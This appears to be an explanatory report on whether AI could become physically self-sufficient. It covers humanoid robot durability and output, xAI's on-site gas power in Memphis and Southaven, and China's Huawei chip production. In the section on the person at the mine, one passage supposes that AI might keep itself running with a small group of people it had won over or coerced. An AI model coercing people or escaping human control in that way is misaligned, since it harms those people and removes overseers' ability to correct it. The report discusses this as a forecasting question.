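Robot hands from leading suppliers in 2026 would wear out after one or two months of warehouse work. They last for 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, and warehouse robots grasp 8,000 to 10,000 objects a day, according to 彭 (2026), in *人形机器人的寿命短板*, a report on robot lifespans for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. One customer said that some hands from the supplier Inspire Robots broke after lifting 5-kilogram loads about 50 times. Inspire called this an isolated case and said that its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in load tests. Simple two-fingered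 grippers last much longer, but they cannot handle the variety of goods in a large warehouse.

The hands that broke cost less than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) a pair. Replacing a pair every month at that price would cost around $17,000 a year, far less than the $260,000 of labour that Binder's round-the-clock robot replaces. The stoppages are probably a bigger problem than the price. The robot still depends on people unless another robot can change the hand, in which case frequent breakdowns merely add to the cost.

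Durability also limits how many robots can be in use at once. If factories make 10 million robots a year and each lasts two years, the fleet cannot exceed 20 million, because by then every new robot replaces one that has worn out. If each robot lasted ten years, the same factories could support a fleet of 100 million.

Cotra suggests that AI might avoid the difficulty by using a different technology. Very capable systems could direct laboratory research and develop small self-replicating machines, partly based on biology, without building a large humanoid workforce. Lee had already said that matching some abilities of the human body might take a radically different technology, just as engineers have built aeroplanes but are nowhere near matching a bird's energy efficiency or its ability to land on a branch. He replies to Cotra that AI would probably find a way eventually, though it might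 take decades. There is very little evidence on either side, and Cotra is unwilling to give this route a very low probability.

### Delivery robots and driverless cars

Lee expects delays because of his experience as a reporter. About six years before the debate, he visited George Mason University to see the wheeled robots that Starship, a delivery company, used to bring people lunch along the pavements at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he thought they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not that widespread, even though the technology needed no great breakthrough. Lee doesn't know exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of reliability problems, maintenance work and thin profit margins.

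Driverless cars were slow to arrive for a different reason. Ten years ago, software from Waymo, Google's sister company, handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, but reaching 99.99 per cent took far longer than many people expected. Waymo's cars now work, but building enough of them to replace most taxis will take years more. Lee thinks humanoid robots will need 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable machines.

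Collier suggested that the financial reasons to automate a chip factory are much stronger than the reasons to automate lunch delivery, and Cotra agreed. In her January post, Cotra had also argued that AI developers already automate as much of their own research as they can, and that they could take over a supplier's work if it is slow to automate. She expects adoption within the industry to lag capabilities by at most a couple of years, even with regulation. So delivery robots are a weak precedent for adoption by AI companies. Waymo is a stronger precedent, because it had plenty of money and strong reasons to hurry, and the last 1 per cent still took years.

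### How many robots there are

Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee said that manufacturing costs tend to fall predictably once production is under way, but that it is much harder to predict when robots will become easy to repair.

Production is growing even faster than in Cotra's example. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output had been doubling every six months. IDC, a market research firm, counted nearly 25,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026).

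Other counts for the same six months differ widely. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists two estimates of the world total, 19,100 and just over 22,000, alongside a Chinese industry alliance's claim of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that another Chinese industry group put China's shipments above 40,000. The group did not disclose how it had counted them. Even the lowest figure exceeds Denain and Rivière's estimate for all of 2025.

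Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. These figures look like such a rise, but Denain and Rivière think that most buyers so far have wanted robots for research or marketing, so the trend may not hold for robots bought to do profitable work. Some humanoids now work in factories. UBTECH, a Chinese manufacturer, uses its robots to move, sort and inspect parts on trial production lines. It sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for about 820 million yuan, or more than $100,000 each with services included. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les robots humanoïdes dans les usines automobiles* that BMW, Hyundai and Tesla also use humanoids in their plants, though several economists and roboticists doubt the promised gains in efficiency.

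If robots suddenly became very useful, gears would be the tightest limit on production. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. The world's present output of two important types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers per robot. But reducers are far easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

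They assume that people would run those factories. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers, plus about 40,000 people to build the plants. That is a tiny workforce for so many robots, and robots might eventually take over much of the work. But the estimate leaves out the miners, chip makers and everyone else further up the supply chain.

Whether a few million robots a year would be enough depends on how large a self-sufficient system has to be. Cotra talks of millions of robot bodies, and Lee of 100 million to a billion. At 5 million a year, and ignoring breakdowns, factories could supply Cotra's millions almost at once but would need 20 years to reach Lee's lower figure. The NASA group wrote that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy, and that still seems true.

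### What chip workers know

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people pick up through practice and never fully write down. Lee thinks that if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the fabs running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault.

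Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge before the people disappear, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questions whether profit would motivate companies to replace a fab's workers. Doing so would save their salaries but might not make the fab run much faster, and he assumes that companies have already automated most of the routine tasks. Cotra answers that the big gain would come from building more fabs. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can easily supply, and, as Collier points out, new American fabs repeatedly face a shortage of trained people. Lee accepts that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects that the main obstacle may be the difficulty of passing on the Taiwanese experts' knowledge.

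In Lee's thought experiment all the knowledge vanishes at once, whereas in Cotra's forecast AI has spent years learning the work before people disappear. His example is therefore a weaker objection to her forecast, provided that the fabs let AI watch, practise and make mistakes. Trial and error could be slow in a fab, where a mistake may not show up for weeks.

AgiBot, the largest maker of humanoids by IDC's count, sent robots to a tablet factory in December 2025. Its staff were confident that the robots would cope easily, but 彭 reports that they then found and fixed dozens of problems with the software, hardware and communications. Nobody had foreseen all those problems, which supports Lee's point about practical knowledge. However, fixing them took months rather than decades, although assembling tablets is much easier than making chips.

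### The person at the mine

Many of the tasks that Lee expects to remain are scattered around the world. Somebody has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable, or crawl under a floor to connect one. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1 per cent of its work, that person has to be in Chile. So a small town of helpers could not serve the whole economy, even if the work took few hours in total.

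Collier raised a similar difficulty about incentives. Training AI for one very specialised job in a chip factory may be profitable, but thousands of obscure suppliers have less reason to do the same. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of these jobs together. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training, and she thinks physical skills could be learned the same way.

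She also proposes a milestone short of complete self-sufficiency, based on how many people AI would still need. These people might not need any expertise, because they could wear cameras and earpieces while AI told them what to do. Cotra thinks a few thousand people could support millions of robots. Lee agrees that unskilled helpers might suffice a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thinks the number would be more like tens of millions.

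Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people. She would like researchers to map the supply chain and track that number as it falls. Once it reached thousands or hundreds, AI might be able to keep itself running with a small group of people who had willingly sided with it or whom it had coerced.

*Explosive growth from substitution* argues that nobody has made a serious estimate of labour's share of costs in the AI supply chain, though researchers could study chip design, fabs, data centres and electricity separately. Such an estimate would be useful, but it would not answer Cotra's question, because a power station may spend very little of its revenue on the engineers who restart it after a failure and still be unable to restart without them.

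### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines three milestones for any sector of the economy, based on what would happen if the people in it disappeared. A sector reaches adequacy when its output would fall by less than 100 per cent, meaning that machines could barely keep it running by themselves. Farming has not reached this point. Farm machinery does an enormous amount of work, but if no human could farm, output would still fall by 100 per cent, as it would have in the year 1000.

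At parity, removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the people would. At supremacy, removing the people would raise productivity. Chess has passed this point, since a human partner adds nothing to a strong chess program.

Machines can contribute a great deal without being adequate. If farmers gave up their machines, harvests would probably fall by well over 90 per cent, but the machines still need farmers to run them. The speed-ups at Anthropic are therefore weak evidence of how well AI would do research alone. Cotra thought that AI agents without human researchers would probably get stuck and that progress would stop within weeks, though she would not have been very surprised if they had already reached adequacy. She expected them to reach it within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year.

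Tests of office work have a similar limitation. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark gives AI realistic tasks from many professions. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, while AI's effect on the economy remained muted. A well-defined task is easier than a job in which the tasks change and earlier mistakes have consequences. In January, Cotra thought AI agents were weaker than people at learning on the job and remembering things over long projects, even where they beat experts at single tasks.

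Cotra applies the same milestones to AI production, which covers the chips, fabs, power plants and everything else AI needs to run. Adequacy in production is close to self-sufficiency, because AI would have to supply all of these without human help. She expects it to come after supremacy in research. By then, AI should be able to learn physical skills from far less data, so the remaining work would mainly be making enough robots and installing AI in enough places. Lee thinks this work would take decades.

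It may be hard to tell when AI reaches adequacy. Cotra points out that no company would hand its research over to AI that could only just do it. A power grid operator would have even less reason to remove all its staff to test whether AI could run the grid.

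## How xAI powered its Memphis data centres

In 2024 xAI put 100,000 AI chips into a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, within four months. The grid could not supply enough electricity that quickly, so the company brought in gas turbines and engines on trucks and generated its own. It has since done the same on a much larger scale for Colossus 2, a second Memphis data centre, where it trains its chatbot Grok. Campaigners have sued xAI over the turbines, so there is an unusually detailed public record of how an AI company gets power without waiting for the grid.

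SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in 2026 and now calls the business SpaceXAI. Its subsidiary MZX Tech owns the power plant.

### Sixty-nine turbines in a year

At its first data centre, Colossus 1, xAI rented small turbines of about 16 megawatts (MW) each. Because it rented them, xAI did not have to wait for new ones to be built (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, 2025). Crews can install turbines of this kind within weeks.

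Colossus 2 is a few hundred metres north of the Mississippi border, and its power plant is on the other side, in Southaven. This let xAI deal with Mississippi's air regulators instead of those in Memphis's county (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*).

The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement with MZX Tech, lists the capacity and arrival date of every temporary turbine at Southaven, which together show how fast the plant grew.

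| Date | Temporary turbines | Capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 18 | 405 |
| Early January 2026 | 27 | 576 |
| Mid-July 2026 | 69 | 1,776 |

The last 42 turbines, totalling 1,200 MW, arrived in about sixteen weeks. By comparison, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that serves the region, plans to have a new 1,500 MW gas plant running by 2032, according to *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* (DiGangi, 2026).

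Outsiders can only estimate how much of the capacity xAI uses. *Musk and Colossus* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the Memphis campus has about 670,000 AI chips and that its computing equipment draws 1,290 MW. Cooling takes additional power, and a power plant without grid backup needs spare generators to cover repairs and breakdowns.

It also has to cope with sudden changes in demand. During AI training, thousands of chips start and stop at the same time. According to Holbrook and colleagues, demand at Colossus 1 jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which strained the turbines' shafts and shortened their lives. On a large grid, the heavy spinning machinery in hundreds of power stations resists such changes. xAI used batteries instead, starting with 150 MW of Megapacks from Tesla, which Musk also runs. A July 2026 satellite image described in Canary Media's *xAI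 has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* shows 720 Megapacks.

The grid has supplied a small share of the power. Memphis's city utility provided less than 160 MW to the two data centres combined, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). In August 2026 TVA's board approved a direct supply of more than 100 MW. On 29 November Musk announced a high-voltage connection that would supply "almost a gigawatt" (1,000 MW), but TVA has not confirmed that figure or given a date.

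xAI needs the connection because the temporary turbines have to go. Under the order, 27 of them must shut down by the end of 2026 and the other 42 by mid-July 2027, and xAI may not bring in any more. Mississippi has approved 41 permanent turbines with a capacity of about 1,200 MW, some of which are late because of what the order calls "supply chain challenges". Even when they are all running, Southaven will have a third less capacity than it had in July 2026. Musk's gigawatt would more than fill the gap, while the supply that TVA has approved might cover less than a fifth of it.

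### From wanting power to having it

A company that wants grid power first asks the utility for a connection. Engineers then study whether the new demand would overload any lines or destabilise the network, since supply and demand have to match almost perfectly every second. If there isn't enough spare capacity, somebody has to build a power station and perhaps a transmission line. Transformers raise the voltage so electricity can travel long distances with little loss, and others lower it at the data centre.

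On-site generation avoids most of these steps, but the company then needs turbines or engines, an air pollution permit, a gas pipeline, and people to build and run the plant.

The table gives typical waiting times. The longer ones come mainly from Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid*, an economist's essay on why power systems expand more slowly than data centres.

| What the company needs | Typical wait | Source |
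|---|---|---|
| The data centre itself | 18–24 months | Knowledge Problem |
| A new power station, from connection request to operation | about 5 years | Pandey and colleagues |
| A high-voltage transmission line | 7–10 years or more | Knowledge Problem |
| A large transformer | 2–4 years | Knowledge Problem |
| A large gas turbine | up to 7 years | Knowledge Problem |
| A small gas turbine | 1–3 years | Pandey and colleagues |
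| A gas engine | 15–24 months | Pandey and colleagues |
| An air permit | often a year or more; 7 months at Southaven | Pandey and colleagues; Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality |
| A short gas pipeline | 19 months for 13 miles in Louisiana | Holbrook and colleagues |

Some of the waits overlap, but the slowest necessary item sets the date.

Developers are partly responsible for the connection queue. Because they fear a long wait, they apply to several utilities at once for sites they may never build. In mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had requests for 35 gigawatts (GW), 68 per cent of it from applicants who did not control the land. Engineers have to study these requests too, which lengthens the queue and gives developers more reason to apply early. Federal rules now encourage grid operators to study requests in groups, which should help, but Pandey and colleagues note that the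 reforms only took hold in 2025.

### What money can buy

A company can get a turbine within a couple of years instead of five by buying another customer's production slot. Manufacturers have sold out of slots until after 2030, but some customers will resell theirs. Holbrook and colleagues found one slot that sold for 16 per cent more than its fixed price, or 46 per cent more with all costs included.

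A premium like that is easy to justify. A gas plant for a 1 GW data centre costs about $5 billion, so a 46 per cent increase in the whole bill would add $2.3 billion. In *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, Gaffney cites an estimate from the energy-data firm Cleanview that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, a 1 GW data centre would earn the extra $2.3 billion in about two and a half months.

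Holbrook and colleagues use a far higher revenue figure of up to $100 billion a year per gigawatt, which would cut the time to about eight days. Their figure is for companies that sell access to their own models, and a company that only rents out chips earns much less. These figures are revenue rather than profit, but the comparison still explains why AI companies accept expensive power. Epoch AI models the capital cost of the Memphis campus at $48.7 billion, and equipment on that scale sits idle for every month it lacks electricity.

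Companies can also pay for equipment that the utility would otherwise have to provide. xAI has agreed to build the transmission lines and transformers for its new TVA supply. In Texas, data-centre developers increasingly build their own gas pipelines. If a pipeline is purely private, its developer cannot force landowners to sell and must change the route if even one refuses.

Skilled workers are harder to get. Large combined-cycle gas plants need boilermakers to assemble the parts that hold high-pressure steam, and the United States has about 10,200 of them. Higher pay can attract boilermakers from other projects, but training more takes time. Holbrook and colleagues expect data-centre construction to be short of 288,000 workers in 2027. One remedy is to do more of the mechanical and electrical work in factories, which cuts on-site labour by about 63 per cent.

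Permission can be the hardest thing to get. Project Jupiter, a New Mexico data centre for the software company Oracle, planned two gas plants that would each emit just under 250 tons a year, the level that triggers a full federal review. After 7,155 public comments, the developer replaced the planned turbines with fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it and would emit about 92 per cent less nitrogen oxide. New Mexico's supreme court still paused the permit proceedings in August 2026. The gas pipeline was due the same month, but the company building it did not yet have an approved route.

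### What Southaven's residents objected to

xAI got its first permission quickly. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator agreed that turbines were "mobile sources", which need no air permit, if they stayed on trailers and left within twelve months. The first ones arrived three days later.

The permanent plant did need a permit, and hundreds of people came to a hearing in February 2026 to oppose it. The permit board unanimously approved the permit in March. Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* notes that the board met on an election day in Jackson, nearly three hours from Southaven. Emails that campaigners obtained suggest that officials were in a hurry. In one, quoted in Our Tupelo (2026), a state official told federal regulators that "upper management" wanted the draft permit ready for public comment by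 mid-January.

Many residents complain about the noise. Gaffney compares it to a plane that is always taking off, and found that a $7 million sound wall did little to muffle it. One family's children said the noise kept them awake. In June 2026 residents filed a proposed class action, saying the plant had lowered the value of their homes.

The other main complaint is air pollution. In April the civil rights organisation NAACP (2026) sued xAI for running 27 turbines without an air permit. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, whose lawyers are helping to bring the case. The NAACP says the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI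 data center pollution* reports that the alleged figure for the enlarged plant is more than 5,000 tons.

These tonnages are the turbines' potential emissions, not measured emissions. American air permits depend on potential emissions, and even the lower figure is nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold.

In June the Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off Colossus 2's power would threaten AI innovation and national security. A Pentagon official told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. Judge Debra Brown let the government join the case but ruled that the government could not end it (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026).

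On 30 October the judge also refused xAI's own request to dismiss the suit. In *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, Stan (2026) reports that the judge found the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. xAI had relied on the state's assurance that they were exempt, but the judge said this assurance did not bind the court. She has not yet decided whether xAI must pay or change anything.

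The NAACP is asking for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $3.4 million a day if the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation. At Cleanview's rates, a campus using 1,290 MW could earn about $39 million a day, so xAI could probably afford the fine. The NAACP also wants the court to order xAI to stop running the turbines, which would be far more damaging.

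xAI therefore got most of what it needed by finding a state that would say yes. This worked for more than a year, long enough to build the data centre and start using it. But the state's assurance did not settle the federal question, and a court can still take away power that the company already depends on.

### From the utility to the turbine makers

Generating its own electricity has made xAI less dependent on TVA and more dependent on gas suppliers and turbine makers. The gas arrives by pipeline from wells that xAI does not own. The permanent turbines come from a few manufacturers, and the late deliveries to Southaven show that xAI has to wait for them as other buyers do.

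Turbine makers also face bottlenecks. The blades have to survive extreme heat and speed, so manufacturers cast each one as a single crystal of nickel alloy, using scarce metals such as rhenium and yttrium. China controls exports of yttrium. Pandey and colleagues identify the blades and the ceramic cores used to cast them as the scarcest parts. xAI's system now includes a power station but not the factories that make power stations, so closure is still incomplete.

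Southaven's capacity tripled in less than four months, while utilities in Binder's model of an automated economy took years to double. xAI could expand faster because it could look for existing turbines, whereas Binder's economy has to manufacture its new power stations. xAI's list includes four generations of the same General Electric turbine, which suggests that the company took whatever it could find. The supply of spare turbines on trailers is limited, and other AI companies are now looking for them too.

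Engines are easier to make than turbines because they run at much lower temperatures and need less of the exotic alloys. OpenAI is about to start a data centre in Texas that runs on more than 500 engines. According to Holbrook and colleagues, the number of manufacturers with large orders for off-grid data centres rose from 12 to 22 in a year. One engine maker, INNIO, expects to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. That growth of roughly 23 per cent a year is very fast for heavy industry, but far slower than the growth of AI compute.

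AI has played little visible part in any of this. xAI got its power quickly by renting equipment, choosing a site near a state border and paying for its own infrastructure, all of which companies could have done before language models existed. Factory assembly also saves labour without AI. AI might help most with connection studies, because they consist largely of simulation and paperwork. Faster studies would shorten the queue, but approved projects would still have to wait for transformers and turbines.

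So far, AI has sped up power construction mostly by making electricity so valuable that equipment manufacturers expand. The speed of this feedback is limited by how fast factories and construction crews can work.

### Five hundred terawatt-hours more

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity worldwide in 2025. The Southaven plant would generate 15.6 TWh, about 3 per cent of that total, if it ran at full capacity for a year.

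The International Energy Agency projected in its November 2026 *World Energy Outlook* that data centres will use about 1,000 TWh in 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the 515 TWh increase. Supplying that increase would take an average of 59 GW, or about 33 plants the size of Southaven's. The agency expects delays in grid connections to limit growth, along with shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit). It says planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support, and that not all will go ahead.

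Data centres use 4 to 5 per cent of US electricity, and the Electric Power Research Institute projects that they will use 9 to 17 per cent by 2030. This uncertainty gives utilities a reason to delay building, because they have to commit money years before the demand appears. If a utility builds for 17 per cent and demand reaches only 9, its other customers may have to pay for the idle plants.

Orders for on-site power suggest demand could reach the high end. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm orders for generators at AI data centres, about 20 GW of which came in the second quarter of 2026. Allowing for spare machines, this is roughly enough to supply the entire worldwide increase the International Energy Agency projects. However, only about 3 GW of American data-centre capacity will run on such power by the end of 2026, and many of the generators ordered could arrive late or go to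 projects that fail.

The agency's projection also looks low beside the growth of AI compute. If AI used a fifth of data-centre electricity in 2025 and accounts for three quarters of the extra 515 TWh, its electricity use would grow about fivefold by 2030. If compute kept tripling every year, as American capacity recently has, it would grow 243-fold over the same period. To fit the projection, each calculation would then have to use about a fiftieth of the electricity it did in 2025.

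Efficiency is improving fast, at least for some uses. Google reported that the energy needed for a typical prompt to its Gemini model had fallen 33-fold in a year. Such gains come largely from better software and smaller models, so they may not continue at the same rate or apply equally to training. Knowledge Problem cites the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption because people found more uses for them. If electricity grows no faster than the agency projects, the tripling of compute will probably have to slow well before 2030.

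### A limit or a price

People in the industry often describe power as the limit on AI. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, calls AI a power-limited industry. OpenAI's Sam Altman answered "Electrons" when an interviewer asked him what would do most to make more compute available.

Holbrook and colleagues think that AI companies can mostly overcome power constraints by spending more. They consider paying twice as much for power, or accepting 30 per cent lower efficiency, an easy choice if it brings a data centre into use sooner. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) are similarly optimistic about SpaceX, which plans to add about 13 GW of data-centre capacity in 2027, roughly as much as Google has built since 1999. By November 2026 SpaceX had 3.6 GW under construction, and Knuhtsen and colleagues had identified sites or projects for more than 9 GW.

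The argument that paying more can overcome a power shortage is strongest for a single rich company. xAI paid more for electricity than grid customers do and got it years earlier. But until turbine factories expand, higher bids mainly affect which buyers get the turbines, as with chips when the fabs are full. Utilities need the same machines, so buyers outside AI may be among those who miss out.

Supply can grow over five or ten years. High prices have already attracted new manufacturers, and 59 GW of extra power could be built if demand were strong enough. The dispute is therefore mostly about how long this would take. For self-sustaining acceleration, the delay matters more than the cost of electricity, because the power industry takes years to expand, which is too slow for a software feedback loop that speeds up over months.

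SpaceX's plan will be a useful test, since the company has money, experience and a willingness to act before it has permits. If it gets most of its 13 GW in 2027, power will look much more like a cost than a limit for the leading companies. That still wouldn't show how much power remained for the others.

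## China's effort to make its own AI chips

China has plenty of electricity, which xAI had to scramble to get. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's fast-growing power supply could help it catch up with the United States. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 GW of data centres in China, against 56 GW in America. But China cannot freely buy advanced chips, because the American government has increasingly restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022.

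Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, a telecoms company that also designs China's leading AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Its Chinese rivals would add little, since Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of China's AI compute production. China is therefore a rare case of a large economy with energy and money that has lost much of its access to one external input.

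### How an AI chip is made

A company such as Nvidia designs a chip's circuits, and a factory called a fab builds them up in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating, and other machines etch or fill the areas the pattern marks. Finer patterns fit more transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, into the same space. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines.

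The wafer is then cut into pieces called dies. An AI chip needs logic dies, which do the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies that supply data fast enough for the logic dies to keep working. Packaging joins them on a slab of silicon that carries thousands of tiny wires. Logic dies can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia's Blackwell chip uses two, along with eight stacks of HBM.

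| Step | Leading companies | Chinese companies |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, Google | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba |
| Lithography machines | ASML | none at the most advanced level |
| Making logic dies | TSMC | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |

Adding chipmaking capacity takes years. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. ASML's customers typically wait a year or more for an EUV machine, which has more than 100,000 parts. Even in a finished fab, production takes months. Epoch AI assumes five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the AI chip that uses it.

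### What Huawei made in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. Because the chips differ in speed, Epoch AI also converts both totals into equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. By that measure, it expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia 23 million.

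The newest Ascend, the 950, does about half as much arithmetic as an H100 and about a seventh as much as Nvidia's B300. The gap is smaller per dollar. If an Ascend 950 with fast memory costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, a given amount of arithmetic costs about 3.4 times as much as on a B300, and a given memory speed costs about the same on both. In practice the gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's software is more mature and uses more of its chips' capacity.

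Many of Huawei's chips also depend on foreign memory. The table gives Epoch AI's best guess at the sources for 2026.

| Chip | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips use foreign memory, but they provide roughly two-fifths of the compute because the older 910C is faster than the 950. Counting only memory, closure is a little under 60 per cent. It would be lower if the count included the imported machines in Chinese fabs or the many logic dies in older Ascends that TSMC made. In 2024 Huawei got round the export controls by buying about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through a shell company.

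Chinese firms also bought around 13 million stacks of foreign HBM in the last months before American controls on it took effect. This stockpile postponed the shortage by about two years, but Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei can make only as many chips with HBM as the memory supplied by Chinese manufacturers and smugglers allows.

### Older machines and smaller dies

Export controls prevent SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from buying EUV machines, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made ones until after 2030. SMIC instead uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to print finer lines, which is slower and costs more. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips.

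Defects are a further problem, especially for large dies. If defects fall randomly across a wafer, the share of dies without any is

yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²).

If 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same density of defects. This drop in yield probably explains why Huawei shrank its logic dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres when it designed the 950. In this example, the smaller die would raise the yield from about 18 to 35 per cent.

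Huawei is also connecting more chips together, and plans to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips this year, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. The larger system has more total computing power, but messages between distant chips must pass through several shared connections, so its performance depends heavily on how well software divides the work.

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack one layer of logic on top of another. It reports that this raised the density of a 2026 phone chip by 54 per cent. AI chips are harder to stack because they are larger and run much hotter. The first stacked Ascend is due in 2030, while Nvidia expects to stack denser layers in 2028. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei announced a faster chip schedule in September, but they still think it is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

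### When the bottleneck moves

Memory is currently the tightest limit on Huawei's output. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was using about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) at the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's model, this rises to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

Even with that twentyfold increase, Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM would rise from about 0.5 to 1 per cent of Nvidia's. Between 2026 and 2028, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would fall from 73-fold to 11-fold, but its advantage in computing done per gigabyte would grow from 2.7-fold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives a gap of about 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. As memory becomes easier to get, SMIC's older lithography matters more.

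China's AI chip output could still grow very fast. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, more than a hundred times what Chinese-made HBM could support in 2026. Nvidia would have made about seven times that amount in 2028. Losing a supplier has therefore left China several years behind, but it hasn't stopped China's chip output from growing.

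Importing chips would help China much more in the short run than making its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping the export controls, calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

### DeepSeek puts Ascend to work

DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia chips.

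DeepSeek has had more success using Ascend for inference (answering users' requests). On 1 December 2026 it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Ascend chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), the chips already handle large-scale traffic. With inputs averaging about 98,000 tokens (pieces of text), replies typically start after 0.28 seconds, and the model then produces 138 tokens a second.

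DeepSeek calculates that each chip brings in about 118 yuan ($16.50) an hour at off-peak prices. At the chip price Epoch AI assumes, a chip that kept earning at that rate would cover its own cost in about seven weeks, not counting the rest of the server, electricity and staff. A company earning that much would buy more chips if it could get them.

The figures are good evidence that Chinese hardware can run a popular AI service, but training is harder because thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicted that Chinese developers would keep preferring Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese chips was unreliable and badly documented.

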